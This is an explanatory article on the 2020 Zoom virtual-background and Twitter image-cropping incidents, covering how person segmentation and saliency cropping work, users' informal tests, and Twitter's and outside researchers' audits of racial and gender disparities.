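# The 2020 Zoom virtual background and Twitter image cropping incidents

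## What happened in September 2020 and how the two systems worked

The 2020 Zoom virtual background and Twitter image cropping incidents were two failures of image software that came to public notice through a single thread on Twitter, now called X. Colin Madland, a white doctoral student at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, posted screenshots of a call on the video service Zoom in which the software had removed a Black colleague's head. Twitter's automatic preview of the screenshots then showed Madland but not his colleague. Zoom denied that bias was involved. Twitter audited its cropping model, published the disparities it measured, and began to withdraw automatic cropping in 2021. Writers on algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how software treats different groups of people, have since used both cases as examples.

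### The thread

A faculty colleague of Madland's had been asking how to stop Zoom from removing his head when he used a virtual background, a feature that replaces everything in the picture except the person with another image. Madland's tweets, reproduced in Kamran's *The biases in our algorithm* (2020), list the advice the colleague received, such as using a plain background and good lighting. None of it worked. Madland then saw the fault himself in a video meeting with the colleague and concluded that Zoom was erasing Black faces. In another tweet, reproduced in Blavity's *Twitter and Zoom slammed for racist algorithms appearing to show preference* (2020), he complained that the software had apparently treated a pale globe in the background as a better face than his colleague's.

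The second problem appeared in the thread. On a phone, the preview of Madland's picture showed only the right-hand side, where he appeared. Twitter cropped any picture that did not fit its preview frame, and readers had to open the picture to see all of it. According to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020), Madland then posted the image with its two sides reversed, and the preview still showed him. This rules out the explanation that Twitter always showed the right-hand side. Within a day, other users began running their own tests, most famously with portraits of Barack Obama and the US senator Mitch McConnell.

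Sources disagree about the thread's date because of time zones. Know Your Meme's *Twitter Image Thumbnail Racial Bias Controversy* gives 18 September 2020, and Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* gives the Friday night, which was also the 18th. The copies of the tweets in Kamran's article are dated 19 September. A tweet's identification number encodes when it was posted, and *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), Twitter's own audit, lists the numbers of three tweets that raised the complaint about cropping. The earliest was posted more than 20 hours before the other two, which fits Madland's place in the sequence. Its number decodes to 00:33 on 19 September in Coordinated Universal Time, when it was 17:33 on the 18th on Canada's Pacific coast, where Madland lived.

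### How a virtual background can remove a head

A virtual background depends on person segmentation, which labels each pixel of an image as person or background. Zoom keeps its implementation private. The fullest public description is in *Seeing Through* (2025), for which Weissberg, Hilgefort and colleagues reverse-engineered a version of Zoom's Windows program.

A common webcam frame measures 1280 by 720 pixels, or 921,600 in all. The program first shrinks it to 256 by 144, or 36,864 pixels, because labelling every pixel of the full frame 25 times a second would overload an older laptop. A neural network then produces a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means background and 1 means person. Each number covers a block of about five by five pixels in the original frame.

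Next comes the clean-up. The program stretches the mask back to full size, which blurs its edges, and applies a sharpening filter to firm up the outline. Finally it lays the person over the new image. In its simplest form the arithmetic for each pixel is

output = m × camera pixel + (1 − m) × replacement pixel

where m is the mask's value at that spot. Take a point where the camera recorded a brightness of 90 and the replacement image, say a beach, has a brightness of 200. With m at 1 the viewer gets 90, the person. With m at 0 the viewer gets 200, the beach. With m at 0.1 the result is 189, which is nearly all beach with a faint trace of the person in it.

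If the network assigns values near 1 to a man's shirt and values near 0 to his head, the formula keeps the shirt and replaces the head with the beach background. The other people on the call see a torso without a head. Stretching and sharpening cannot fix this, because they only refine the outline the network has already produced. The published description includes no step that checks whether a body has a head.

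The opposite mistake leaves part of the real room visible, and this is probably what happened with the globe. If the network gave the pale, round object high values, its pixels would have appeared unchanged in the finished picture. On that reading, the network mislabelled the globe and the face separately, without comparing them.

The advice about lighting and a plain wall was sensible, since a person who stands out from the background should be easier to separate from it. A physical green screen makes this easier still, because the software can remove one known colour. It also lowers the system requirements. Westcliff University's *Zoom Virtual Background* lists a dual-core processor as enough for a still background with a green screen, but lists a newer chip with at least four cores for a still background without one.

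Only a few other technical facts about Zoom's model are public. Intel says the feature relies heavily on deep learning and uses an Intel software library. It also reports working with Zoom to bring the version without a green screen to computers with common built-in Intel graphics, starting with Zoom 5.0.3. Weissberg and colleagues found a convolutional network, a standard design for image tasks, that takes two video frames and the previous mask as input. They assume Zoom chose this design to steady the outline when people move quickly. The design could also carry a mistake from one frame to the next, but this is a guess that no published test has checked.

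This mechanism explains how a head can vanish, but not why the colleague's did. All of those findings come from version 5.9.3, which is later than any version in use in September 2020, so a different network may have removed his head. There is also no public account of whose pictures Zoom used to train the network, or of how often it fails for people with darker or lighter skin.

### How Twitter decided what to show

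Users uploaded millions of pictures a day in all shapes, and Twitter wanted a tidy timeline that showed many tweets at a glance, so it cropped them for previews. It had previously used face detection to aim the preview at the most prominent face. Twitter acknowledged in its January 2018 announcement, *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, that the old detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none. When the detector found no face, the preview showed the middle of the picture.

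The replacement used saliency, which is how likely people are to look at a given part of an image. Researchers measure it with eye trackers, which record where a viewer looks. People tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. A model trained on these recordings can estimate where people would look in a new image.

Twitter built its model on DeepGaze II, an existing academic system. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, set out how that system works. It begins with a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects, and takes from it a set of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly various visual patterns appear in each part of the picture. A small second network boils these down to one number per location. The system blurs the result slightly and adds a bonus for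 being near the centre, because people tend to look there whatever the picture contains. The last step turns the numbers into probabilities:

Q(x, y | I) ∝ exp( [R(U(F(I))) ∗ G](x, y) + log Q(x, y) )

Here, I is the image, F extracts the feature maps, U enlarges them, R is the small second network, G is the blur, and log Q(x, y) is the bonus for central positions. The left-hand side is the predicted probability that a viewer looks at the point (x, y).

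DeepGaze II was too slow for a site that had to crop every picture as soon as it arrived, so Theis and colleagues at Twitter made it smaller through knowledge distillation and pruning. For distillation, they had ten copies of the large model produce an averaged saliency map for each picture in a big collection, then trained a lighter network mainly to imitate those maps. The training gave imitation a weight of 0.9 and real gaze records a weight of 0.1, so any skew in the large models' predictions could have passed into the lighter network. For pruning, they estimated how much accuracy each feature map contributed relative to the computing time it used, and removed the maps with the lowest ratios one at a time. The resulting network ran about ten times faster, with no loss on the accuracy measure they used for comparison.

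Accounts of the training data differ slightly. Yee and colleagues name SALICON, MIT1003 and CAT2000, three public datasets of where people look in pictures. Theis and colleagues trained on the first two and kept CAT2000 for evaluation. Twitter may have retrained the production model on all three, but neither paper mentions this. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane note in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that the 2018 announcement refers only to "some third-party saliency data". Tech Brew reports that the people whose gaze such datasets record are often students on college campuses.

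Once the model had scored a picture, a separate piece of code made the cut. Yee and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps.

1. The model divides the picture into a grid of points and predicts a saliency score for each one.
2. The cropping code takes the position of the highest-scoring point, the focal point, along with the shape that the preview has to fill. It repeats the job for every shape, since phones and browsers need different ones.
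3. If the left and right halves of the saliency map nearly mirror each other, the code ignores the focal point and keeps the centre of the picture.
4. Otherwise it trims either the width or the height, never both, and keeps the focal point inside the frame.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) describes the last step more simply, with the crop centred on the top-scoring point. This is only possible when the point is far enough from the edges of the image. Otherwise, the crop has to shift to stay within the image, which leaves the point off-centre.

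The second step matters most for what Madland saw. Yee and colleagues call it argmax selection. The code always takes the highest score, however small its lead. Unlike Twitter's, other cropping methods use the whole saliency map, for instance by looking for the frame with the largest total score.

### A worked example

For example, a picture might be 600 pixels wide and 3,000 tall, with one face near the top, another near the bottom and blank white between them. The preview's height must be 0.56 times its width, close to the 16:9 shape of a television screen. The picture is too tall, so the code keeps the full width and cuts the height to 0.56 × 600, or 336 pixels.

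Suppose the highest-scoring point on the upper face is 250 pixels from the top and scores 8.1, in arbitrary units, while the highest-scoring point on the lower face is 2,750 pixels down and scores 8.0. The code centres a 336-pixel band on the point with the higher score, so the preview shows pixels 82 to 418 and leaves out the other 89 per cent of the picture, including all of the second person. If the lower face's score rose by 2.5 per cent, to 8.2, the preview would instead show pixels 2,582 to 2,918 and leave out the first person.

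If the upper focal point had been only 100 pixels from the top, a band centred on it would have started 68 pixels above the picture, so the code would have used pixels 0 to 336 instead.

The example assumes that the map fails the symmetry test, perhaps because one face is slightly to the left. If both faces were exactly on the midline, the map might pass. The code would then keep the middle of the picture, from pixel 1,332 to pixel 1,668, and the preview would show only white.

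Madland's screenshots showed two people side by side, so the code kept the full height and trimmed the width. If one face scores higher on either side, swapping the two people moves the focal point with that face, and the preview still shows the same man. This matches what Madland found, though it may not happen every time because the scores partly depend on the rest of the picture.

### Neither system was facial recognition

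Much of the coverage wrongly called both systems facial recognition. The US privacy group EPIC did so in the title of *Zoom, Twitter Failures Highlight Discriminatory Impact of Facial Recognition* (2020), and NZ Herald made the same mistake. The Independent's *Twitter’s photo algorithm prioritised white faces over black ones* referred to Zoom's "facial recognition technology".

Neither virtual backgrounds nor image cropping requires facial recognition, which compares a face with stored faces to establish or confirm someone's identity. A virtual background has to separate a person from a room, whoever the person is. Twitter's model had to predict where viewers would look, and it scored text and dogs just as it scored people. Madland's term for Zoom's software, face detection, is closer because it means finding a face without identifying the person. But the published description of Zoom's pipeline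 has no separate step for finding faces, and Twitter had stopped using face detection for cropping in 2018.

Calling the two systems facial recognition affects which evidence counts. EPIC backed its case with a 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST, which found racial bias in facial recognition products from many vendors, and it renewed its call for a moratorium on face surveillance. Error rates for matching faces do not measure how often a segmentation network mistakes a head for background, or how often a crop removes one of two people. A test of Zoom's feature would have to count the pixels of real people that the network labels as background and compare the totals across skin tones. A test of Twitter's crop would have to count how often the focal point lands on each person in a picture of two people.

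## What the screenshots and users' own tests could show

### The dispute over Zoom

Madland based his conclusion about Zoom on one comparison within a call, in which the software kept his head but removed his colleague's. EPIC relied on the same comparison when it cited the screenshots as evidence of discrimination. The fault had persisted through several remedies the colleague tried before Madland saw it. But skin tone is not the only difference between two people in separate rooms. Their cameras, lamps, walls and chairs also differ, and any of these could affect where the network draws a person's outline.

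Zoom's answer appeared in a June 2021 Reuters report, which the Cyprus Mail printed. Damien Hooper-Campbell, the company's chief diversity officer, said that "bias was not at play" and blamed a combination of the user's distance from the camera, his headphones and his seating position. The report includes no measurements to support this and no explanation of how Zoom reached its conclusion.

All three factors are plausible. Zoom's network, at least in the later version that Weissberg and colleagues examined, works on a picture only 144 pixels high. A head that fills a quarter of the frame's height is 36 pixels tall in that picture, and 18 at twice the distance. Headphones change a head's outline, and a tall chair back can merge with it.

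Even so, these causes do not rule out bias. Suppose that, at two metres from the camera, the software erased the heads of 2 per cent of light-skinned users and 20 per cent of dark-skinned users. Distance would have contributed to every failure, but the software would still have worked much worse for dark-skinned users. Hooper-Campbell's explanation rules out bias only if the software would have been just as likely to erase the head of a white man in the same chair, wearing the same headphones. The simplest check would have been for Madland to sit in the chair himself.

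Madland told Reuters that the problem subsided after his colleague bought a green screen and better lighting. This would fit whether the network had missed the head because of its skin tone or because of the headphones. With a green screen, which can be any plain fabric according to the University of Illinois' *Did you know there is a green screen feature in Zoom?*, the software doesn't have to find the person, so it would help in either case. Better lighting could also help in both cases, because it brings out dark skin in a dim room and sharpens the outline of everything else. If the colleague began using both at about the same time, it is also unclear which of them helped.

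Lighting is also hard to treat as a separate cause. Darker skin reflects less light, so the camera receives less light from it under the same lamp. Google regarded this as a fault to correct in its own video service, Meet. In the same Reuters report, its product leader Niklas Blum described a feature that brightens people who look dark because, for example, they are sitting in front of a window. Google was also asking laptop makers for more control over camera exposure. If a virtual background needs a brighter lamp for a Black user than for a white one, poor lighting is part of how the bias works.

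Other users' complaints add cases but don't show how often the problem occurred. In an undated post on Zoom's developer forum, *Zoom does not recognize black people hair*, an instructor describes teaching a class with a Black co-worker while both used a picture of space as their background. The software cut off the co-worker's hair and made her look bald. This suggests that hair may matter as well as skin, because a full, loosely edged hairstyle is hard to trace on a coarse grid. But if the space picture was dark behind her head, black hair could have seemed to vanish even though the mask had kept it.

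In July 2021 a user called piR (2021) asked on Zoom's community forum whether virtual backgrounds were more likely to erase people of colour. A respondent whom the forum labels an employee replied that nobody had reported any "inclusivity issues" with the feature. Taken literally, this was wrong, since Reuters had published Hooper-Campbell's response to such a report the month before, but the employee may have meant only complaints made through Zoom's own channels. When piR linked to an article in the online magazine OneZero and asked whether Zoom had any documentation on the problem, piR was told that the company kept inclusivity in mind when it updated the software, and that users could send feedback.

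### A test that could settle the Zoom question

In a useful experiment, testers would recruit many people with a wide range of skin tones and seat each one in the same chair, at the same distance from the same camera, with the same lamps and backdrop. Everyone would use the same version of Zoom on the same computer, first without headphones and then with them. The testers would save both the raw camera picture and Zoom's output, outline each head by hand, and measure how much of it the software had replaced. Then they would repeat the session with a dimmer lamp, a darker wall or a greater distance, changing one thing at a time.

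If Zoom's account is right, distance and headphones should make the software erase more of a person's head, by about the same amount for everyone. Madland's account implies that it should erase more for people with darker skin in identical conditions. Both accounts would be partly right if the software worked equally well for people with darker and lighter skin under bright lamps but not in dim light. Neither Hooper-Campbell's reply nor the forum answers mention a test of this kind.

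The choice of score matters too. Researchers commonly grade segmentation by intersection over union, which divides the area where the software's outline and the correct outline overlap by the total area that either one covers:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of pixels that the software labels as person, and B is the set that actually shows the person. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a person covers 300,000 pixels, 40,000 of them head, and the software keeps everything except the head. The score is 260,000 / 300,000, or about 0.87, which is fairly high even though the whole head is missing. A test of Madland's complaint would therefore have to score the head separately.

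Photographs suitable for part of this work became available in 2025. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, a set of 10,318 photographs of nearly 2,000 people, taken in 81 jurisdictions with their consent. The benchmark labels the pixels of each person in 28 categories, including facial skin, so a tester can score faces separately from bodies. Sony AI's *Data Card* lists skin tone, hair type, illumination and camera distance among the recorded details. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, include lighting, camera distance and camera hardware among the conditions known to affect how well models perform on images of people. This gives some support to Zoom's point about distance, and a fair comparison therefore has to hold those conditions steady.

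Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) quotes Alice Xiang, the project's lead researcher, as saying that a lack of ethically sourced public images makes even a first check for bias difficult. It reports faults in other tasks, such as models that got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyles, but gives no segmentation error rates by skin tone. FHIBE consists of photographs rather than webcam video, but a tester could feed them to Zoom through a virtual camera, a program that passes stored images to a video service as if they came from a webcam. Until someone does, any FHIBE results will be about models other than Zoom's.

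The same limit applies to Google Meet. Blum and his colleague Stéphane Hulaud told Reuters that work on the lighting feature had led Meet to set up inclusion tests and require them for all its products. That feature begins by separating the user from the background, so segmentation errors would directly affect it. Reuters reports no results from the tests, and good results for Google's model would not show that Zoom's worked equally well. Reuters also mentions unnamed studies in which other cropping systems made more errors with darker skin, partly because their training pictures mostly showed lighter-skinned people. These studies make Madland's suspicion reasonable, but they do not show how well Zoom's software worked.

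### The Obama and McConnell pictures

Twitter's crop was much easier to test, because anyone with an account could post a picture and look at the preview. On 19 September 2020 the US programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall images with Barack Obama's portrait at one end, Mitch McConnell's at the other and a long white gap between them. Prabhu and colleagues give the size as 583 by 3,000 pixels, which was too tall for the preview to show both men. The preview showed McConnell both when he was at the top and when he was at the bottom.

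As with Madland's reversed screenshot, the swap rules out a simple preference for one position, and a little algebra shows why. DeepGaze II, the system behind Twitter's model, adds a bonus for position to a score for content. Let M and O be the highest content scores in the two portraits, and let t and b be the bonuses for the top and bottom positions. McConnell's win at the top means that M + t > O + b. His win at the bottom means that M + b > O + t. Adding the two lines and cancelling the bonuses leaves M > O, however large the bonuses are. (This ignores small effects that the surroundings may have on each portrait's score.)

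But M and O are scores for whole portraits, which include the expression, clothes and backdrop as well as the skin. Users quickly saw this problem. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes one theory that McConnell's red tie attracted the crop and Obama's blue one did not. In a further test with the ties swapped, McConnell still appeared in both previews. The theory was plausible, though. When Prabhu and colleagues later ran the original picture through Apple's saliency model, the highest-scoring point was on McConnell's tie, while Google's cropping tool picked Obama.

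In *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, Höppner (2020) reports that inverting the colours did bring Obama into the preview. Inversion replaces each pixel value v with 255 − v. This reverses every difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels but keeps its size, so the amount of contrast, measured this way, cannot have been the only reason the crop favoured McConnell. The result makes lightness a more likely explanation but does not prove it, because inversion also turned both faces into photographic negatives and the white gap black.

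Other differences between the portraits remained. Prabhu and colleagues found that McConnell's was about 12 per cent taller than Obama's, at 936 pixels against 838. Höppner suggests that McConnell's wide smile may explain the result. A cleaner test would have changed only the skin tone in a single portrait, or averaged over enough pairs of people for differences in smiles and ties to even out.

### What the flood of examples could not measure

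Users then tested stock photographs, newsreaders, cartoon characters and dogs, with different backgrounds and numbers of people. Hackaday reports that the preview showed the lighter face in most of these tests, even when users controlled for clothing, background or sharpness. Masters of Media describes a test with two photographs of Michael Jackson, in which the preview showed the one where his skin was lighter. A bot then distorted the picture until neither face was recognisable, and the preview still showed the same area. Colour or contrast may therefore have mattered more in that picture than anything specific to a face.

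But in two tests by Höppner's outlet, the German broadcaster DW, the preview left out the white man. One test paired the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, and the other paired the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise. Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, suggested facial hair as a factor in Madland's picture and, according to Gizmodo (2020), got mixed results from his own informal tests.

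These examples prove that the crop could leave out a Black person in favour of a white one, and that it could do the reverse. They cannot show how often either happened, because people choose what to post. Suppose 1,000 users each test a different pair, and the preview shows the white face in exactly half. If one in five of the users who see the white face post the result, but only one in fifty of the others do, there will be 100 posts that seem to show bias and 10 counterexamples. If the preview instead shows the white face 70 per cent of the time, the same posting rates give 140 and 6. The share of posts that seem to show bias rises only from 91 to 96 per cent, a difference that someone scrolling through them would hardly notice.

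This kind of selection probably took place. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four campaigns against suspect algorithms, including this one, and coded 1,800 of them by hand. They concluded that sharing and expressions of outrage seemed more important than careful hypotheses and evidence in raising awareness and getting a response. Examples that spread this way are a poor sample of how an algorithm usually behaves.

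Höppner notes that other users reproduced Arcieri's result. But Twitter's code always chose the highest-scoring point, so the same picture should give the same crop every time. Repeated tests of the Obama and McConnell image therefore still cover only one pair of portraits.

### The test with 92 pairs

The researcher Vinay Prabhu, who later wrote a larger study with Whaley and Birhane, tried to avoid these problems that same weekend. He took faces from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits with consistent face position, lighting and expression, and posted 92 pictures that each paired a Black face with a white one. The preview showed the Black face in 52 pictures and the white face in 40.

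This slight lead for Black faces could easily be due to chance. If the crop were equally likely to choose either face, 92 pictures would give a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The 95 per cent margin of error puts the true share of crops that choose the white face, for pictures of this kind, between 33 and 54 per cent. The test is therefore evidence against a large preference for white faces under those conditions, but not against a small one. Yee and colleagues also judged the test too small to be conclusive.

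Gizmodo disregarded the count because so many informal tests pointed the other way, but that reasoning gives the number of posts too much weight. Prabhu told VentureBeat, in *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, that some people were already treating the ratio of 40 to 52 as proof that the crop was not racist, and that he was reconsidering whether to run the full experiment. He had also come to think that trying to build an unbiased saliency crop was misconceived.

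A sounder objection, reported by Hackaday, was that studio portraits with perfect lighting and white backgrounds do not resemble what people post. A white background could well favour darker faces, since saliency models respond to contrast. But this cannot fully explain the result, because Prabhu and colleagues later ran 2,000 pairs of Black and white faces from the same database through Twitter's published model, and it kept the white face in 1,395 of them, or 70 per cent. At that rate, 92 pairs should have produced about 64 white faces, and a count as low as 40 would be extremely unlikely. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the layout, the selection of faces or the version of the model.

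In January 2021, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, three students at Bern University of Applied Sciences, repeated the exercise on Twitter itself for their paper *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*. They used 30 pairs of computer-generated faces, posted each pair in both orders and ran every test three times. The preview showed the lighter face in 14 pairs and the darker face in 14, while in the other two the result depended on the order. The paper's title overstates the evidence, because with 28 consistent pairs the margin of error for the lighter face's share runs from about 31 to 69 per cent, and the students found no conclusive proof that there had been a racial bias before September 2020 for Twitter to fix.

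Prabhu and colleagues came to distrust all such counts, including their own. They found that changing the lighting, the background shade or the proportions of the image could radically alter which group came out ahead, and warned that testers could therefore easily produce whatever result they wanted.

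## What controlled tests of the cropping model found

### Twitter's test before release

Twitter had tested its cropping model for racial and gender bias before users saw it. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), which Twitter published about two weeks after Madland's thread, describes the procedure. Testers joined two faces into one picture in random order, ran the saliency model on it and noted which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. Twitter reported that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias, and admitted that it should have published the method when it introduced the model.

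Two hundred pairs are too few to reveal a moderate bias. Even a model with no preference will rarely split 200 pictures exactly in half, and the 95 per cent margin for chance is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. A tester would therefore treat anything from about 86 to 114 white faces as consistent with no bias. Now suppose the model really chose the white face 54 per cent of the time, as Twitter's later audit found. The average result would be 108, well inside that range, and only about one test in five would fall outside it. To detect a bias of this size four times in five, Twitter would have needed about 1,200 pairs per comparison.

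The test had a better chance of finding a gender bias. The later audit found that the model chose women 58 per cent of the time, and a test with 200 pairs would detect a bias of that size about three times in five. Twitter may have missed the bias by chance, or it may have used faces on which the model behaved differently. Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) notes that the later audit gave no further details of the earlier test.

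### The 2021 audit

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities through Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and used the gender and ethnic group it records for each person. They left out pictures from before 1950 to avoid black-and-white photographs.

Yee and colleagues posted their paper on 18 May 2021 and revised it on 9 September. The revised version lists 2,788 pictures: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. The other 1,285 pictures in the dataset presumably belonged to groups below the study's minimum sizes.

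The racial labels are rough and a poor guide to how light or dark a particular face is. According to Prabhu and colleagues, "Black" covered African Americans and Yoruba people, while "white" covered ten ethnic groups, including English, Serbian, Greek, Armenian and Jewish people. Wired reported that the researchers had hoped to use Gender Shades, a dataset sorted by skin tone, but ran into licensing problems.

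For each of the six pairings of the four groups, the researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of pictures. They placed the two pictures in each pair side by side, filled any difference in height with black, and recorded which picture contained the focal point.

They judged the results by demographic parity, under which the model should choose each group in half of the images that pair them. Yee and colleagues define a departure from parity as

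P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

Here R = 1 means that the focal point falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is the imbalance the tester will tolerate. If the focal point falls on the white person in 54 per cent of pictures and the Black person in 46 per cent, the ratio is 0.46 / 0.54, or about 0.85. The model therefore fails if ε is 0.1, which makes the minimum ratio 0.9, but passes if ε is 0.2, which lowers the minimum to 0.8. The paper sets no value for ε and instead reports how far each result is from 50 per cent.

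Twitter's summary of the audit measures gaps from an even split, so the 54 to 46 result above is a gap of 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people. Among women the gap was 7 points, and among men it was 2. The model also favoured women over men by 8 points, although some users had posted examples in which it chose men over women. Users had been discussing possible gender bias in the crop since January 2019, according to Shen and colleagues.

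Some groups differed more than these averages show. Wired reports that the model chose white women over Black men 64 per cent of the time, and over white men 62 per cent of the time.

Yee and colleagues give a margin of 1 point either way for these results, but it covers only the random choice of pairs. With 213 white women and 10,000 pairs, each white woman's picture appears about 47 times in a comparison. Drawing more pairs would shrink the margin without showing how the model treats anyone else. A rough margin for a fresh set of similar photographs comes from a standard formula for comparing two ranked samples of sizes m and n:

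1.96 × √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The formula assumes that each picture has a fixed score and that the two groups score about equally. It gives about 4.5 points for the comparison among women and 2.8 among men. The 7-point gap among women would therefore probably appear again with new pictures, but the 2-point gap among men might not.

### How a small lead becomes a large gap

Part of the problem is argmax selection, the rule that always picks the highest score. Suppose 1,000 users post the same news photograph, in which a white woman's face scores 8.1 and a Black woman's scores 8.0. All 1,000 previews would show the white woman. If the code instead chose between the faces at random, in proportion to their scores, about 503 previews would show the white woman and 497 the Black woman.

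Yee and colleagues call this amplification argmax bias. They found that scores for different people in a picture usually differ only slightly. In a group photograph of AI researchers, using the second-highest-scoring point instead of the highest moved the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top. They were especially concerned about widely shared pictures, because the audience keeps seeing the same person and may come to associate that person alone with the event. They left measuring this effect to later work.

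Across many pictures, the size of the gap also depends on how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to race. Suppose white faces score 0.1 higher on average, and the difference between the two faces in a picture follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The white face scores higher in 54 per cent of pictures, because hats, smiles and lighting usually affect the scores more than the average lead does. If everyone has the same expression and lighting, the standard deviation might fall to 0.2, and with the same average lead the white face would score higher in 69 per cent of pictures.

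### The outside audit

Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane used nearly uniform portraits of people with neutral expressions from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers had stated their own race and gender. They arranged the faces in the same format as the Obama and McConnell picture. Each face was 887 pixels tall, which removed the difference in height between the original portraits, and 1,226 pixels of white separated the two faces.

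The team made 500 such pictures for each of the six pairings and ran them through the Twitter model and through cropping systems from Google and Apple. Apple's system offers only one preset crop, so Prabhu and colleagues applied Twitter's cropping rule to Apple's saliency map. Any difference between the Twitter and Apple results therefore comes from the saliency models.

The table gives the number of pictures in which each face remained after cropping, in the same order as the groups in the first column. Google's counts add up to less than 500 because its crop landed on the white space between the faces in 17 to 22 per cent of pictures.

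| Pair | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, white women | 91, 409 | 209, 180 | 396, 104 |
| Black men, white men | 206, 294 | 265, 128 | 363, 137 |
| Black men, white women | 52, 448 | 299, 99 | 389, 111 |
| Black women, white men | 256, 244 | 196, 193 | 385, 115 |
| Black women, Black men | 269, 231 | 120, 294 | 339, 161 |
| White women, white men | 351, 149 | 119, 287 | 183, 317 |

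Twitter's model chose the white woman over the Black woman in 82 per cent of pictures, and the white man over the Black man in 59 per cent. The same preferences were much weaker in Twitter's own audit, at 57 and 52 per cent. The more uniform portraits may account for some of the difference, as in the bell-curve example. The model's preferences for women and for white people also seem to have combined. It chose white women over Black men by 448 to 52, but chose Black women and white men almost equally often.

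Apple's and Google's systems favored Black faces over white ones among both men and women, though Google's lead of 209 to 180 among women could be due to chance. In the paper's figures, Apple's model kept the Black face in 1,533 of the 2,000 pictures that paired a Black person with a white one. This contradicts what Birhane told Computer Vision News (2022), that Apple's algorithm, like Twitter's, preferred white faces.

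These counts do not show which company's system was fairest in everyday use. Small changes to the pictures could push the results in any direction, so Prabhu and colleagues present their method, rather than the particular ratios, as their main contribution. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for a good score on it.

### Why the model may have preferred white faces

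Yee and colleagues ran a variant of their experiment to test whether the preference came from the portraits themselves or from combining them. They gave the model each picture separately, recorded the highest score it assigned, and compared these scores across every possible pair. The preference for women over men barely changed. The preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the racial preference reversed in favor of Black men.

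The racial gap in the main experiment must therefore depend partly on how each picture affects its neighbour's scores. The black filler was probably not responsible, because the results were similar when the researchers scaled every picture to the same height, which left no empty space to fill. The joined pictures are also closer to what users complained about, since Twitter's model scored a whole image at once.

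Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast may explain the pattern. Most of the celebrity photographs appeared to have dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The focal point sometimes fell on an eye, and dark eyes stand out more against lighter skin. In a small extra comparison, the model chose Asian people over white people 60 per cent of the time (±4 points). The researchers thought darker eyes might be the reason, but they had too few pictures of Asian people to include the comparison in their main results.

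The researchers offer a similar explanation for the gender gap. Women's pictures tended to have higher maximum scores than men's, but their median scores did not show the same difference. Make-up could produce this pattern by adding contrast in a few places. They call all of these explanations "only suggestive and not conclusive" and add that contrast would not excuse the disparity.

The outside audit casts doubt on the background explanation, which Yee and colleagues had supported with the 92-picture test. In the audit, Twitter's model strongly favoured white faces even though a white strip separated the portraits. Apple's model favoured the darker faces, as one would expect given that Apple lists contrast as one of its main influences. The audit does not undermine the eye explanation, because the contrast between an eye and the surrounding skin does not depend on the backdrop. Neither team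 tested that explanation, for example by changing only the eye colour in a portrait.

Race labels may also stand in for more specific features. *Future research directions*, a web page that accompanies the outside audit, suggests that measurements such as nose width or facial proportions might predict saliency scores better than race does. Researchers could test this with the Chicago database, which includes these measurements.

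Another possible cause is the human gaze data Twitter used to train the model, which Yee and colleagues did not examine for bias. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) compared saliency models with recordings from 27,384 viewers in eight datasets. Black viewers' fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) lasted about 12 per cent longer than white viewers', and differences by age were larger still. A model trained mainly on one group's gaze may therefore predict another group's less well. But fixation length does not show whose face a viewer looks at first, so this finding cannot explain why Twitter's model favoured white faces.

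### Crops that left out women's heads

Users had also complained of male-gaze crops, which show a woman's body and leave out her head. Some feared that the model had been trained on gaze data mostly from heterosexual men, and that its crops reflected where those men looked.

To test this, Yee and colleagues randomly chose 100 pictures of men and 100 of women from their celebrity collection. Every picture was at least 1.25 times as tall as it was wide and had more than one area of high saliency, which made a crop away from the head more likely. Even so, at most 3 crops in each group of 100 missed the head. In those, the model had usually picked out something like a badge or the number on a sports shirt. A smaller check, with ten pictures of each gender in clothes that exposed more skin, gave similar results.

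Prabhu and colleagues found a far higher rate of male-gaze crops. Most of the users' examples had come from red-carpet events, so the team gathered 336 photographs of women from seven albums of such events on Walt Disney Television's Flickr account. Twitter's model produced a male-gaze crop in 138 of them, or 41 per cent. The rate ranged from 19 per cent in an album from the 2016 Emmy awards to 79 per cent in one from the 2016 ESPY sports awards.

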